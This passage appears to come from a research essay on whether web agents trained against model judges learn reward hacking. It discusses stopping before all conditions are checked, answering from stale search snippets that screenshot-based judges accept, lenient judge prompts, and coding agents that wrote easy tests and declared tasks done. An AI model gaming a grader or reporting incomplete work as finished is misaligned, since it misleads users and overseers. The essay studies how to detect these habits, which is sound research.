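Yang and colleagues also looked directly at what had gone wrong in 100 failed attempts on Online-Mind2Web, drawn from several versions of their agent. They sorted them by hand:

- 51 came from the website or the connection, such as pages that would not load, blocked access and CAPTCHAs. The team had run these tests without the commercial browser service that it used for official scores, which helps with such obstacles.
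- 27 came from reasoning or missing knowledge. Often the agent met most of the conditions in a shopping or search task but overlooked one or more, such as colour, size or rating.
- 13 came from misreading or mishandling the page.
- 9 came from unclear tasks or, in a few cases, from a judge that had failed a correct attempt.

Excluding website problems and faulty tasks or verdicts, the agent was responsible for 40 failures, 27 of which were reasoning failures. An agent might overlook one condition out of five because the judge that rewarded it checked only some of the conditions, or because a small model loses track of a long list. The analysis can't distinguish these explanations because it pools agents from different points in training, so it doesn't show whether overlooked conditions became more common.

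The sample also leaves out the attempts that the judge passed, which could have taught the agent a habit. A matching analysis of 100 passes, ideally from early and late in training, would have been more useful for this question.

### A verifier that did not affect training

The *WebHarbor* experiment used a much stronger second check. The team trained an agent on 2,288 tasks from 123 of its offline website copies. The agent started from the same warm-start model as Yang and colleagues' 4B agent, and GPT-4.1 again decided the reward. A script also checked each task, but the team only logged its result during training.

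Human reviewers wrote the scripts. Depending on the task, a script checks the facts in the answer, whether the agent visited the pages the task depends on, and how the site's database changed. If the agent had to book a cabin, the database must contain that booking and no unrelated changes. If the agent only had to look something up, the database must be unchanged.

An agent judge, a model that can inspect files, then examines the same attempt. It receives a rubric, the complete trajectory and the screenshots, and it can also look at the site's code, the databases from before and after the attempt, and the script's code and verdict. It can't overrule the script. It is much better informed than the judge that set the reward, but because it can see the script's verdict, its check is not independent of the script's.

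*WebHarbor* uses the scripts and the agent judge to compare three agents on a test set of 306 tasks: the warm-start model, the agent that Yang and colleagues trained on live sites, and the agent trained on the copied sites. It also tests them on 226 WebArena tasks. The table shows these results beside the scores on the two live-web benchmarks.

| Test and check | Warm start | Trained on live sites | Trained on copied sites |
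|---|---|---|---|
| Online-Mind2Web, model judge | 47.0 | 67.0 | 70.4 |
| WebVoyager, model judge | 60.2 | 74.1 | 81.2 |
| *WebHarbor* test set, agent judge | 35.5 | 25.7 | 41.5 |
| *WebHarbor* test set, verifier | 29.1 | 19.7 | 30.0 |
| WebArena, scripts | 26.1 | 20.4 | 28.8 |
| WebArena without automatic login, scripts | 21.2 | 16.8 | 26.1 |

On the live-web benchmarks, where a model grades each attempt, both trained agents improved by 14 to 23 points. When scripts did the grading, the agent trained on live sites did worse than the warm-start model it began from. On the *WebHarbor* test set it scored 19.7%, the same as the original model before any web training. The agent trained on copied sites gained 0.9 points under the verifier (about three tasks) and 6.0 points under the agent judge (about 18 tasks). On WebArena, the agent trained on copied sites solved 65 tasks, versus 59 for the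 warm-start model and 46 for the agent trained on live sites.

The scores in the WebVoyager row are hard to compare because they come from different judges. *WebHarbor* reports that GPT-4.1 scored its own agent, and the same model also gave the reward in training. The other two figures come from Yang and colleagues, who used GPT-4o.

Training may have taught both agents to satisfy a model judge more than to complete tasks, which would explain why the gains in the table shrink as the check becomes stricter. *WebHarbor* does not claim this. It treats the agreement between the verifier and the agent judge as a sign that the test set is reliable, and the gains over the agent trained on live sites as evidence that its copied sites are good training material. There are also several other possible explanations for the shrinking gains.

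### Different sites and different tasks

The simplest explanation for the agent trained on live sites is a mismatch between training and testing. Its training tasks mostly asked it to find public information, but around a third of the tasks in the full *WebHarbor* collection require logging in, and a similar share require changing something on the site. An agent that has practised searching and answering may get worse at filling in and submitting forms, even if the judge never made a mistake.

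The scores fit this explanation fairly well. The agent's score fell by almost the same amount under the verifier (9.4 points) and the agent judge (9.8 points). If the agent had become better at making failed work look successful, we might expect it to fool the agent judge more often, widening the gap between the two scores. But this is a weak test, because an agent judge that can open the database should catch false claims that GPT-4.1 would miss with three screenshots.

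*WebHarbor* also allowed more steps, with a cap of 50 throughout training, compared with 15 and then 30 for the agent trained on live sites. A tight cap favours hurrying, so some of the difference between the two agents may come from the cap rather than the websites.

The mismatch can't explain the results of the agent trained on copied sites. The test set has 306 tasks across 153 sites, with at most two per site, so every site has exactly two. This agent had trained on 123 of those sites, so 246 of the test tasks were new tasks on sites it had already seen. Its verifier score still barely improved, which is the hardest result to reconcile with the idea that training simply made the agent better at using websites.

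### Verifiers that reject correct work

The *WebHarbor* verifier may have missed some of the improvement, because scripted checks can reject valid solutions. A script that requires a visit to a certain page will fail an agent that found the right answer on another page. Whether that agent took a shortcut depends on whether the other page was good enough evidence.

Large gaps between the two checks also appear in models that were not trained on GPT-4.1's verdicts. The team ran several general-purpose models in the same browser set-up. GPT-6 Astra scored 86.7% by the verifier and 95.4% by the agent judge, a gap of 8.7 points. In a set-up built around a coding tool, its gap was 12.7 points, slightly larger than the 11.5 points of the agent trained on copied sites. At such high success rates, most of the disputed attempts were probably correct.

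Strict scripts would also widen the gap as the agent improved, because they would have more correct attempts to reject, but this explains only part of the change. For the warm-start model, the verifier's score was 82% of the agent judge's. At the same ratio, the agent trained on copied sites would have scored about 34% by the verifier instead of 30%, a difference of about 12 tasks. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a larger open model, scored slightly higher than this agent by the agent judge (43.4%), but its gap was only 6.6 points.

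The gap between the two scores is also an imperfect measure of disagreement. With GPT-4.1 as the agent, the scores were 11.5 points apart, but the checks disagreed on only 6.5% of the attempts that had both verdicts, so the two scores must cover somewhat different sets of attempts. The agreement rate avoids that problem. It was 90.6% for the warm-start model and 87.0% for the agent trained on copied sites, the lowest of any model tested. Agreement would be expected to fall if the agent had learned to please the judge, but this drop is small.

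For the test set, the team kept only tasks on which the scripts and an agent judge had agreed about most attempts by five larger models. The 4B agents were not among them, so their typical mistakes did not affect the selection. Disagreement may be more common on the tasks the team left out.

### One run each

The smaller differences may well be due to chance. If the two agents' test results are treated as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is about four points on either test set. The agent trained on copied sites gained 0.9 and 2.7 points, both less than one standard error, and its 6.0-point gain under the agent judge is not clearly beyond chance. The agent trained on live sites fell 9.4 points on the *WebHarbor* test set, more than twice the standard error, and 5.7 points on WebArena. *WebHarbor* compared its agent with the live-trained one task by task and found the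 difference statistically significant on both test sets.

Those calculations cover only chance in which tasks are in the test. Results also vary between training runs, and *WebHarbor* trained a single 4B model, citing limited computing power. The two main runs by Yang and colleagues give a rough idea of the size of this variation. The agent trained with GPT-4.1 as the judge and the one trained with its copy had almost identical average scores over three benchmarks (68.4% and 68.3%), but the first scored 5.2 points higher on WebVoyager and 4.7 points lower on DeepShop. Some of that may be due to the judges, which were similar but not the same. It still suggests that a five-point difference on one benchmark is weak evidence about the effect of a reward.

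### The missing verdict

The two *WebHarbor* checks can show that a finished agent's work is poor, but not whether the training judge would have passed it. Testing that would require GPT-4.1's verdicts on the same 306 attempts, with the same three screenshots and the same prompt as in training. If GPT-4.1 passed a larger share of verifier failures after training than before, and a human reading confirmed that the attempts had really failed, there would be good reason to think that the agent had learned to exploit the judge.

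The *WebHarbor* team may already have the data for a version of this test, because training logged the verifier's result beside GPT-4.1's reward. If the two were plotted over the 100 rounds of training, a reward that kept rising after the verifier's results levelled off would be evidence of reward hacking, while a steady rise in both would be evidence against it. The paper reports results only for the finished agents.

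On present evidence, judge-pleasing plausibly explains why the agent trained on copied sites gained so little under the verifier. It is less likely to explain the decline of the agent trained on live sites, where the change of tasks explains more.

### Scores and habits

These scores are all totals, so even a clear case of reward hacking would not show which habit caused it. When an attempt passes a judge but fails the verifier, the agent might have stopped too soon, relied on a search-results page, settled for the wrong product or left a form unsubmitted. The attempt might also have been correct and the verifier wrong.

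Neither team counted how often each of these occurred as training went on. The closest measure comes from Yang and colleagues, who searched each step of the agent's reasoning during evaluation on Online-Mind2Web for four kinds of phrase: summaries of earlier attempts, diagnoses of an obstacle such as a CAPTCHA, plans to try again another way, and statements that the task's conditions had been met. Between the start of training and round 80, the share of steps with a summary rose from 14.5% to 21.4%, and the share with a diagnosed obstacle rose from 14.2% to 23.7%. The agent also became more likely to write that the conditions had been met.

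This could mean the agent was checking its work more carefully. The training judge saw the agent's tool calls and final answer but not its private reasoning, so these statements could not have directly earned a pass. But the search only detects wording, and an agent can write that a sofa meets every requirement without having looked at the price. The team describes the counts as indicators, not as labels of what the agent was doing.

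The same analysis includes a measure that bears more directly on a shortcut habit: the average length of an attempt, which fell from 14.0 steps to 8.9 over those 80 rounds.

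## Stopping early

An agent stops early when it calls the done action with a plausible answer before checking all of the task's conditions. *SHIELDA* (2025), a framework for handling faults in AI agents, attributes this to agents relying on partial signs of success or shallow checks when no error is visible.

In the dentist attempt, the agent stopped after three steps with the search still set to Quincy. In its reasoning, it described Quincy as the "zip code 98011 area" and declared the task complete, then called done. The judge caught the mistake, so the attempt received no reward. Whether the agent learns to stop early like this depends on how often the judge passes similar attempts and on the reward it would have got by continuing.

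### What an agent gains by finishing

Under the usual reward rules, an agent that keeps working risks reaching the step cap, which earns 0, the same as a wrong answer. A hurried answer may pass, so the hasty agent in the invented example could earn more than the careful one.

This pressure was probably strong in OpenWebRL. Before reinforcement learning, the agent averaged 14.0 steps on Online-Mind2Web, apparently with a limit of 30. Training began with a limit of 15, so many attempts must have run out of steps before reaching an answer. Any attempt that ended sooner at least had a chance of a reward.

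A strict reward can create the same incentive. *EchoSpec* (2026) examined Search-R1, a method that uses reinforcement learning to train models to answer questions by searching. The reward was 1 if the answer exactly matched the known one and 0 otherwise. Every training question had an answer, so declining for lack of evidence earned 0, the same as a wrong guess. On separate questions with the evidence deleted, the model declined 47% of the time before training and only 3% to 14% of the time after it, across three runs. The change took fewer than 100 training steps. Declining to answer is not the same as searching for longer, but in both cases training drives out behaviour that can never earn anything.

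The judge's limited view adds to the incentive to stop early, because a skipped action leaves no screenshot. If the agent never looked at a sofa's rating, the last three screenshots will show a sofa, a price and perhaps a cart, and nothing in them will contradict the claim that the sofa has four stars. The action history lists every tool call, so the judge could notice that none of them concerned ratings, but it would have to spot the omission in a long text while the screenshots look fine.

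However, a short attempt can be easier to check, because three screenshots cover about a third of a 9-step attempt but only a fifth of a 14-step one. The judge might therefore favor short attempts even when the agent takes no shortcuts, since correct work is easier to confirm when more of it is visible. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025), which introduced Online-Mind2Web, found that two older judge designs agreed less with human annotators as attempts by OpenAI's Operator agent grew longer. If the same is true of a judge used in training, it would reward long correct attempts less reliably than short ones.

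### Fewer steps, more passes

In OpenWebRL, the average attempt fell from 14.0 steps to 8.9 and from 10,900 tokens to 7,900, while judged success rose. Yang and colleagues report this mainly to show that longer individual responses did not make whole attempts longer. The shorter attempts could mean that the agent had become either more efficient or hasty.

Part of the fall in average step count may come from agents succeeding more often. Xue and colleagues found that for three of the six agents they tested, failed attempts took nearly twice as many steps as successful ones, mostly because of repeated actions and unexpected pop-ups. An agent that fails less often will therefore take fewer steps on average, even if nothing else changes.

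Suppose, as a rough estimate, that failures take exactly twice as long as successes. If success rose from 47% to 67%, the official scores before and after training, the average would fall from 14.0 steps to about 12.2. Even if every attempt succeeded, the average would be about 9.2, still above the measured 8.9. Unless this agent's failures took much more than twice as long as its successes, the attempts themselves must have become shorter.

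The number of steps could have fallen without the agent skipping anything. The agent can put several tool calls into one step, and it may have learned to do so more often. Counting tool calls would show how much of the fall came from this.

The agent may also have stopped repeating futile actions. *LiteResearcher* (2026) reports this in an agent trained to answer research questions, with a model comparing its answers to known correct ones. Over 420 training steps, average reward rose from about 0.42 to 0.70, the number of turns fell from about 30 to 24, and the share of attempts cut off for exceeding the model's context window fell from 28% to 2%. The team attributes all three changes to the agent no longer repeating such actions. A judge that has the correct answer should seldom pass a hasty guess, so attempts can become shorter even under a fairly sound reward.

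*WebAgent-R1* (2025), which trained a text-only web agent on self-hosted sites with scripted rewards, reports that the number of interactions rose and then fell, and also interprets the fall as efficiency. But in *T1* (2026), which trained an agent to work in a command-line terminal, the average number of turns rose from 10.4 to 20.7. The share of test tasks the agent solved rose from 49.4% to between 55% and 57% for most of the early part of training. Its reward depended on how many test assertions passed, so extra work could earn more reward. Whether the step count rises or falls therefore depends on the reward and the agent's starting habits, and a fall alone is weak evidence that the agent is stopping too early.

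Comparisons with other agents make the figure of 8.9 steps look more suspicious. The 235-billion-parameter model that supplied the warm-start examples averaged 11.5 steps on Online-Mind2Web and succeeded on 63.7% of tasks. The trained 4B agent passed about as often with fewer steps, so it was either unusually efficient or passing with less thorough work. In Xue and colleagues' tests, Operator was both the most successful agent and the most thorough. It took 2.6 times as many steps as a human annotator on the tasks it completed, and human evaluators judged it successful on 61.3% of tasks.

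There is also evidence that the agent was not rushing. It improved most on the hard tasks, which took a human annotator at least 11 steps, and its success rate on them rose by 22.3 points. Rushing should hurt performance most on these tasks. However, GPT-4.1 scored this evaluation from three screenshots, just as it had in training, so it could have missed the same omissions.

Higher success also doesn't show that the individual steps got better. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026), the reward for whole attempts at a multi-turn coding task rose by 0.331 during training, while the average quality of single steps fell by 0.097.

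The falling step count in OpenWebRL probably reflects some real efficiency. How much haste came with it is impossible to tell from averages.

### A preference for short examples

An agent can learn to finish quickly from its warm-start data, before reinforcement learning starts. For each task, OpenWebRL included only the passed attempt with the fewest steps in this data, and broke ties by choosing the one with less text.

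This rule usually selects an attempt without detours or repeated clicks. But if the judge has passed both a careful attempt and a careless one, the rule tends to favour the careless one, because skipping a check saves steps.

A hypothetical example shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose one in ten passes is a false success, independently of the others, and false successes are always shorter than true ones. For a task with three passes, the team would keep a false success whenever at least one of the three was false. The chance of that is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, compared with 10% if the team picked a pass at random. In practice, some false successes are long, so the actual effect would be smaller.

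Imitation training treats every example as correct. If an example ends before the agent has checked the rating, the agent learns to call done before checking it. Reinforcement learning then starts from a policy that already stops early, and the habit persists if a lenient judge keeps passing those runs.

The step counts give little sign that this happened on a large scale. The warm-start agent averaged 14.0 steps, more than the 11.5 of the model whose shortest successes it had imitated. That is not conclusive, since a small model may get lost more often and take more steps on average while still quitting too soon on some tasks. A better test would train two warm-start agents on the same tasks, one on the shortest passed attempts and one on random ones, and compare how many conditions each checks. Yang and colleagues compared several warm starts, but they varied the number of examples, the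 mix of tasks and the amount of training.

### Training with caps of 10, 15 and 30 steps

If a tight step cap teaches haste, an agent trained under one should do worse on long tasks even when it later has plenty of room. Yang and colleagues trained agents from the same warm start with different caps and allowed every agent up to 30 steps at test time. These are the official success rates, in per cent:

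| Step cap in training | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web | DeepShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15, then 30 | 74.1 | 67.0 | 64.0 |
| 30 only | 66.7 | 65.4 | 63.3 |
| 15 only | 70.1 | 65.0 | 63.3 |
| 10 only | 70.6 | 60.7 | 57.3 |

The agent trained with a cap of 10 steps did as well as the 15-step agent on WebVoyager but worse on the other two benchmarks. This matches the length of the tasks, since the large model averaged 8.0 steps on WebVoyager, 11.5 on Online-Mind2Web and 14.2 on DeepShop.

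Either haste or lack of practice would produce this pattern. If a task needs 12 steps, no attempt can truly succeed under a 10-step cap. Every honest attempt earns 0, and dynamic sampling discards the group unless the judge wrongly passes an attempt that ended early. The agent therefore trains on such a task only when the group contains a false success. A tight cap could both deprive the agent of practice at long tasks and teach it to cut them short.

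The drops are also modest for tests of this size. The 10-step agent solved about 19 fewer of the 300 tasks on Online-Mind2Web than the two-stage agent, and about 10 fewer of the 150 on DeepShop. These differences are roughly 1.6 and 1.2 standard errors.

Haste alone does not easily explain the result of the run with a cap of 30 steps throughout. That agent was under the least pressure to finish, yet it did no better than the 15-step agent on the longer benchmarks and did worse on WebVoyager. Yang and colleagues suggest that a medium cap stabilises early exploration, and that allowing longer attempts later helps the agent with longer tasks.

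An agent that had learned to rush under the 10-step cap would still tend to finish within about 10 steps when allowed 30, so it would help to know how many steps each of these agents took at test time.

The team also tested its 8-billion-parameter agent with a limit of 50 steps instead of 30. Success rose by 2.7 points on Online-Mind2Web and 0.8 on WebVoyager, and fell by 2.0 on DeepShop. These small changes could mean that the agent finishes its work by step 30, or that it habitually quits much earlier, such as at step 9.

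### How often agents answer too soon

The most direct measurements come from search agents, which send queries to a search tool and read the results without operating a browser. *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* (Shao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) introduced SeekBench, a benchmark that labels the evidence an agent has found at each turn as clear or unclear, and as sufficient or insufficient for the question. An ideal agent answers if and only if its evidence is both clear and sufficient. Experts annotated 190 attempts, and the full evaluation covered 28,493.

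*DoGBench* (2026), a study of agents that write documentation, cites SeekBench's finding that agents trained with reinforcement learning answered without enough evidence in 76.5% of attempts. The rate is high, but showing that training caused the behaviour would require the same count for the models before training. Some of those answers may also have been correct, because a model can already know the answer.

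Agents can also stop searching early when search results agree. In *EchoSpec*'s tests, several results repeated the same claim and crowded out the primary evidence. The share of attempts that reached that evidence fell for all three agents, from 53–72% with one repetition to 20–31% with eight.

The figures are less clear for agents that operate a graphical interface. *Are We There Yet?* (2026) tested models on desktop commands of the kind blind users might give. Of 2,148 attempts that completed part of the task, 410 (19.1%) had a termination failure, but this includes agents that went on too long or repeated an action as well as those that stopped too early. *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026) counts an attempt as an "early stop" if it ended without a final answer, even if it reached a 30-step limit. Its counts of 24 and 28 early stops for two agents therefore don't measure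 how often they quit too soon.

Some agents stop too late. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) found that agents often correctly judged a source useless but kept querying it. A search agent trained with reinforcement learning did this too. Telling the agents more about the situation changed when they stopped, but they still didn't base that decision on the evidence.

Stopping too soon and searching too long may therefore both happen because the decision to stop depends only loosely on what the agent has found. *DoGBench* cites another finding that suggests this: models may rely on superficial cues for stopping, such as the number of turns. A reward that favours finishing could easily push an agent that relies on such cues to stop sooner.

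Fu's *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents* describes agents that reasoned about which tests the evaluation would probably run, wrote a few easy ones, and declared the task done when those passed. They aimed for what they guessed the grader would accept, without tampering with any tests. Fu found that forcing the agent to continue in a crude loop, or giving it better imitation data, reduced the problem considerably, but considers the cause unclear. These findings are one author's observations from training and evaluating such agents, and Fu published no counts. A web agent could acquire a similar habit without guessing anything about its judge, since training strengthens whatever behavior passes.

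### Restarting stopped attempts

A researcher could tell an efficient agent from a hasty one by making it continue. For each attempt that the agent ended itself, the researcher would restore the browser to its state at that moment, cancel the done action and allow, say, ten more steps. A verifier would score the answer before and after. The extra steps should correct many wrong answers if the agent had stopped too soon, but change little if it had already done all it usefully could.

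Running the test on agents from several stages of training would show whether the habit is learned. If agents were learning haste, the share of wrong endings that ten more steps could repair would grow. The test would need websites that can return to an earlier state, such as the offline copies in *WebHarbor*, which rules out most live sites. It would also need a neutral instruction to continue, because telling the agent that it has missed something gives it new information. Resuming the correct attempts as well would show how often extra steps do harm.

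*Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026) comes closest to this. Its research agent tended to settle on the first defensible explanation and write its report after one shallow pass, so the researchers added an outside loop that could prevent it from stopping. In both cases the paper describes, the agent continued past the point where it would have stopped, though in one it kept its original answer.

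An unchanged answer is ambiguous, because the agent may have been right to stop or may have failed to revise a wrong conclusion. *DoGBench* cites research in which language models struggled to retract an earlier inference when new evidence contradicted it. A stronger agent or a person could continue from the same point. If they reached the right answer by checking one more condition, the original agent stopped too early, regardless of what it would have done if it had continued.

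An agent that checks its own work can still stop too early. In *VLAA-GUI* (2026), the agent derives a list of visible success criteria from the instruction and can finish only when all of them are met. Because the agent could leave a requirement off the list, the system adds a separate model to check each claim of completion.

Preventing many premature decisions may also improve outcomes only slightly. *DeepRewind* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam et al., 2026) gave a research agent a control layer that blocked risky conclusions and reversed those that later evidence contradicted. Premature commitments fell by 59.1%, but the share of expected insights that the agent found rose by only 3.6 percentage points. These commitments were conclusions reached during an investigation, not decisions to end it, but the result is still a reason to measure how early stops affect outcomes as well as how often they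 occur.

Restarting a task from the beginning is a poor substitute for resuming where the agent stopped. OpenWebRL's 4B agent passed over 90% of tasks at least once in four independent attempts, so it can often complete tasks that it fails on a single try. But four attempts also give a lenient judge four chances to pass a failure by mistake. If the judge passes 20% of failed attempts, a task that the agent always fails still has a 59% chance of passing at least once.

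An easier check would need only saved trajectories and a list of the actions each task requires. *WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh et al., 2026) scores agents on such lists as well as on outcomes. In one task, the agent must read a chat history before creating a file with the new time of a client meeting. Applying such lists to attempts from early and late in training would show whether the shorter attempts left out necessary checks or only unnecessary steps.

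## Answering from search-result snippets

An agent can also stop too soon by answering from a page of search results. It reports what it reads in a snippet, the few lines of text under a result's title, without opening the page itself. It can do the same with the cards on many shop and directory sites, which show a name, a price and a rating. This is harder for a judge to catch than a skipped check, because the screen often shows exactly what the agent reported.

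### A store's holiday hours

Suppose a user asks what time a hardware store in Duluth closes on December 24. The top search result is the store's own holiday page, with the snippet "December 24: 8 am to 8 pm". The search engine copied that text last winter. The store has since updated the page, and this year it closes at 5 pm. The agent reads the snippet and answers 8 pm without opening the page.

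A judge like the one Yang and colleagues used would receive a last screenshot showing the store's name with the hours 8 am to 8 pm beneath it, so the strongest evidence available to it would support the wrong answer. The judge can't visit the store's site to check, so it will probably pass the attempt, and the user will arrive at six o'clock to find the store closed.

The action history contains a clue, since it lists a search and no visit to the store's page. But the judge would need some reason to treat the missing visit as a fault when the answer matches the screen.

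In a longer task, the judge may not even see the snippet. If the user also asked whether the store sells tree stands, and the agent spent five more steps finding out, the results page would no longer be among the last three screenshots. No screenshot would then show the closing time, so the judge couldn't tell whether the agent had read it on the store's page, taken it from a snippet or made it up.

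Whether this becomes a habit depends on how well agents do when they open the page instead. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an agent that opens the store's page gives the right hours 80% of the time and otherwise earns 0 because it gets stuck on a bot check or runs out of steps. An agent that always answers from the snippet is right 60% of the time. A verifier would give them average rewards of 0.80 and 0.60. A judge that passes every right answer and a share *f* of the out-of-date ones would give the second agent 0.60 + 0.40*f*, which is more than 0.80 when *f* exceeds 50%. With a screenshot supporting the out-of-date answer, *f* could be close to 100%, well above the rates at which researchers have found that judges pass failures in general.

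GRPO scores each attempt relative to the others in its group. If all five attempts pass, some from the snippet and some from the store's page, dynamic sampling discards the group and the agent learns nothing from it. But if four attempts pass with the snippet and the fifth gets stuck on the store's site, the fifth gets an advantage of −2.0, and training makes all its steps less likely, including the click on the store's link. The pressure towards snippets therefore comes largely from sites that are hard to use, which are common on the live web, as the hand-read failures in OpenWebRL showed.

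OpenWebRL favors short warm-start examples, which could also encourage agents to answer from snippets, because doing so usually takes fewer steps than answering from the page.

### Telling a judge to believe what it cannot see

*WebVoyager* (2024), which introduced the benchmark of that name, includes a prompt for a judge that receives the task, the screenshots and the agent's final response. Under this prompt, the judge should trust the screenshot if the response contradicts it, but "choose to believe the content" if the response includes something that no screenshot mentions. The judge must also not make assumptions based on information missing from the screenshots, which is in tension with the instruction to believe unmentioned content.

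The rule makes sense for PDFs. When the paper's agent opened one, the system gave the agent the extracted text, so a correct answer could come from a document that no screenshot showed. But for the longer version of the hardware-store task, the same rule requires the judge to accept 8 pm.

*WebVoyager* also tested how many screenshots the judge needed. It had GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that reads images, judge 300 tasks with different numbers of screenshots, and measured its agreement with human labels using kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect.

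| Screenshots shown | Attempts the judge passed | Agreement with humans | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.7% | 75.3% | 0.51 |
| 2 | 55.3% | 79.7% | 0.59 |
| 3 | 54.3% | 81.3% | 0.62 |
| All | 58.3% | 85.3% | 0.70 |

GPT-4V passed fewer attempts when it was given fewer screenshots, so the rule did not make it accept every claim it could not check. If it had, GPT-4V should have passed more.

The table's results for false successes are less reassuring. Between one screenshot and all of them, the pass rate rose by 10.6 points and disagreement with the human labels fell by 10.0 points. Together, these changes imply that false failures fell by 10.3 points, while false successes rose by 0.3. The additional screenshots helped the judge recognise correct work but did not reduce the number of failed attempts it passed. That fits the hardware-store case, where the full set of screenshots would still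 show 8 pm. However, the figures combine every kind of failure, and the agent had not been trained against this judge.

Yang and colleagues' judge prompt repeats several of these instructions almost word for word, but it requires unseen content to be consistent with the screenshots and the action history. An answer can meet that condition without any support in the record. In the hardware-store attempt, for example, nothing conflicts with 8 pm.

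In the dentist example, the agent took the dentist's name, address, distance and rating from the results list and never opened his profile. The judge objected to the search location but not to the source. This is only weak evidence of how the judge treats sources, since a results list is a reasonable source for a distance and a rating, and there may have been nothing to object to.

### Search agents and the choice to read

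The choice between snippets and pages is easier to study in search agents, because they usually have separate tools for searching and reading. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (Wan, Wang et al., 2026) describes a typical design. One tool returns web addresses with snippets, and another fetches a page and has a small language model answer a question from its text. The agent, a 7-billion-parameter model, gets up to ten turns and is rewarded only for its final answer, so reading a page earns nothing unless it improves that answer.

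These agents train on questions with known answers, so an out-of-date closing time should be marked wrong, but the comparison can be loose. Wan and colleagues began with the F1 score, a common reward that measures how many words the answer shares with the reference, and point out that it can be high for a wrong answer. For the hardware store, I calculate that "8 pm on December 24" would earn 0.8 out of 1 because it shares four of its five words with "5 pm on December 24". Using a language model to judge whether the answer was correct produced much better agents.

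He, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *WebSeer* that agents trained in this way search too little. They say models tend to assemble an answer from the information they already have instead of looking for more, so earlier agents such as Search-R1 often stop once they have "a superficially plausible answer". The argument rests partly on how few tool calls those agents make, but making few tool calls, like a low step count, could also reflect efficiency.

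Their own training began with a warm start on long example attempts, in which the model checked its proposed answers with further searches and revised the wrong ones. In the reinforcement learning that followed, the agent could submit an answer up to 20 times in one attempt, with feedback on each try and a smaller reward the more tries it needed. They compared this with ordinary GRPO, which allowed only one answer. The table shows accuracy and the average number of tool calls for their 14-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, and on SimpleQA, which has short factual questions.

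| Training stage | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calls | SimpleQA accuracy | SimpleQA calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 62.9% | 3.57 | 65.4% | 3.76 |
| After the warm start | 68.8% | 13.43 | 76.2% | 10.82 |
| Warm start, then GRPO with one answer | 67.3% | 7.38 | 76.0% | 6.15 |
| Warm start, then repeated answers | 70.9% | 7.91 | 78.9% | 8.61 |

GRPO with a single answer cut tool calls by 45% on HotpotQA and 43% on SimpleQA. Accuracy fell by 1.5 and 0.2 points, which could be due to chance on tests of about 500 questions. Rewarding the final answer did lead the agent to make fewer calls, but most of the calls it dropped seem to have been unnecessary. It still made far more calls than before training. The reward in the team's main method penalized very long outputs, which could reduce calls whether or not they were useful.

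Allowing repeated answers preserved more of the calls, especially on SimpleQA. Accuracy was about three points higher than with a single answer, only a little more than one standard error on each benchmark. He and colleagues note that after this training the agent rarely made fewer than five calls, although the reward did not penalise making too few. They take this to mean that checking is worth the extra calls when the reward depends on being right.

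This is some evidence against the idea that outcome rewards always teach agents to stop reading pages, at least when wrong answers can be detected. A lenient judge on the live web often misses them, which weakens the agent's incentive to check. The team also restricted searches during training to Wikipedia, where the agent probably saw few snippets as unreliable as outdated opening hours.

These counts also combine searches with page visits and other tool calls. An agent could halve the total by dropping repeated searches while still reading every page it needed, or by no longer reading pages at all. Counts of how often trained agents open pages are hard to find, so it is unclear how much of the drop in calls came from reading fewer pages.

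### Five baseball players

One printed attempt shows snippet answering in detail. He and colleagues asked which hand each of the first five picks in the 1998 Major League Baseball draft batted with. The model, which had not yet been through the team's training, opened the page of the first player, Pat Burrell, and got him right. It answered for three of the others from snippets:

- Corey Patterson's snippet stated that he batted left, which was correct.
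- Mark Mulder's snippet described him as a left-handed pitcher. The model concluded that he batted left, which happened to be true, although some players pitch with one hand and bat with the other.
- J. D. Drew's snippet described him as a right fielder, which is a position on the field. The model wrote that the page called him a right-handed batter. He batted left.

It gave up on the fifth player, Jeff Austin, after one badly worded search. The trained agent opened a page for every player, tried a new search when Austin's page didn't help, and got all five right.

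The Drew answer is worse than an out-of-date one because the model claimed support that the snippet did not contain. A hurried judge might still accept it, since the word "right" appears in the snippet. The example shows that a model can answer from snippets before reinforcement learning begins. Lyu and colleagues found that a model is more likely to learn to exploit a judge's loophole if it already uses it often before training. If the same applies here, snippet answering would be one of the first habits a lenient judge reinforced.

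### When a snippet is enough

Patterson's snippet is also the best argument for leaving the habit alone, because it stated the fact directly and opening his page would have added a step without changing the answer. In another example from He and colleagues, a smaller model had to name the profession of Ansel Elgort's character in the film *Baby Driver*. It found "getaway driver" in a snippet and tried to confirm this on another site, but the page failed to load, so it answered from the snippet and was right. A judge that failed this attempt because the model hadn't read a page would penalize a sensible decision.

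An agent can reasonably answer from a snippet without opening the page when the snippet states the fact outright, refers to the right person or place, and concerns something unlikely to have changed since the search engine copied it. Drew's snippet doesn't state the fact outright, and the store's hours may well have changed. Prices, stock levels and flight times also usually change too often to rely on a snippet.

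*WebVoyager* compares an agent that operated a browser with a version of GPT-4 that browsed mainly through pages fetched by the search engine Bing and could not use many websites' own controls. On tasks set on Google Search, the browser agent succeeded 76.7% of the time and the Bing-based system 60.5%. On Google Flights, the figures were 59.5% and 2.4%. The Bing-based system read fetched pages as well as snippets, so the comparison gives only a rough idea of how much answering from snippets matters for different tasks, but it does show that stored text helps little when the answer depends on live data.

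This distinction also suggests a way to tell sensible effort-saving from a shortcut habit. Researchers could give an agent matched questions about stable facts, such as a founder's birthplace, and facts that change, such as closing times, and count how often it opened a page for each. An agent that had learned to save effort sensibly would open pages more often for the changing facts, while one that had learned only what the judge accepts would have little reason to. Repeating the counts at several points in training would show whether the difference was shrinking.

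### Taking answers out of the results

Trainers who build their own websites can keep the answers off the results page. In its prompts, *WebHarbor* told its coding agents that for every task that should require reading a detail page, the answer must not appear in a result's title or snippet, or in the number or order of results. The right item also must not be the only result.

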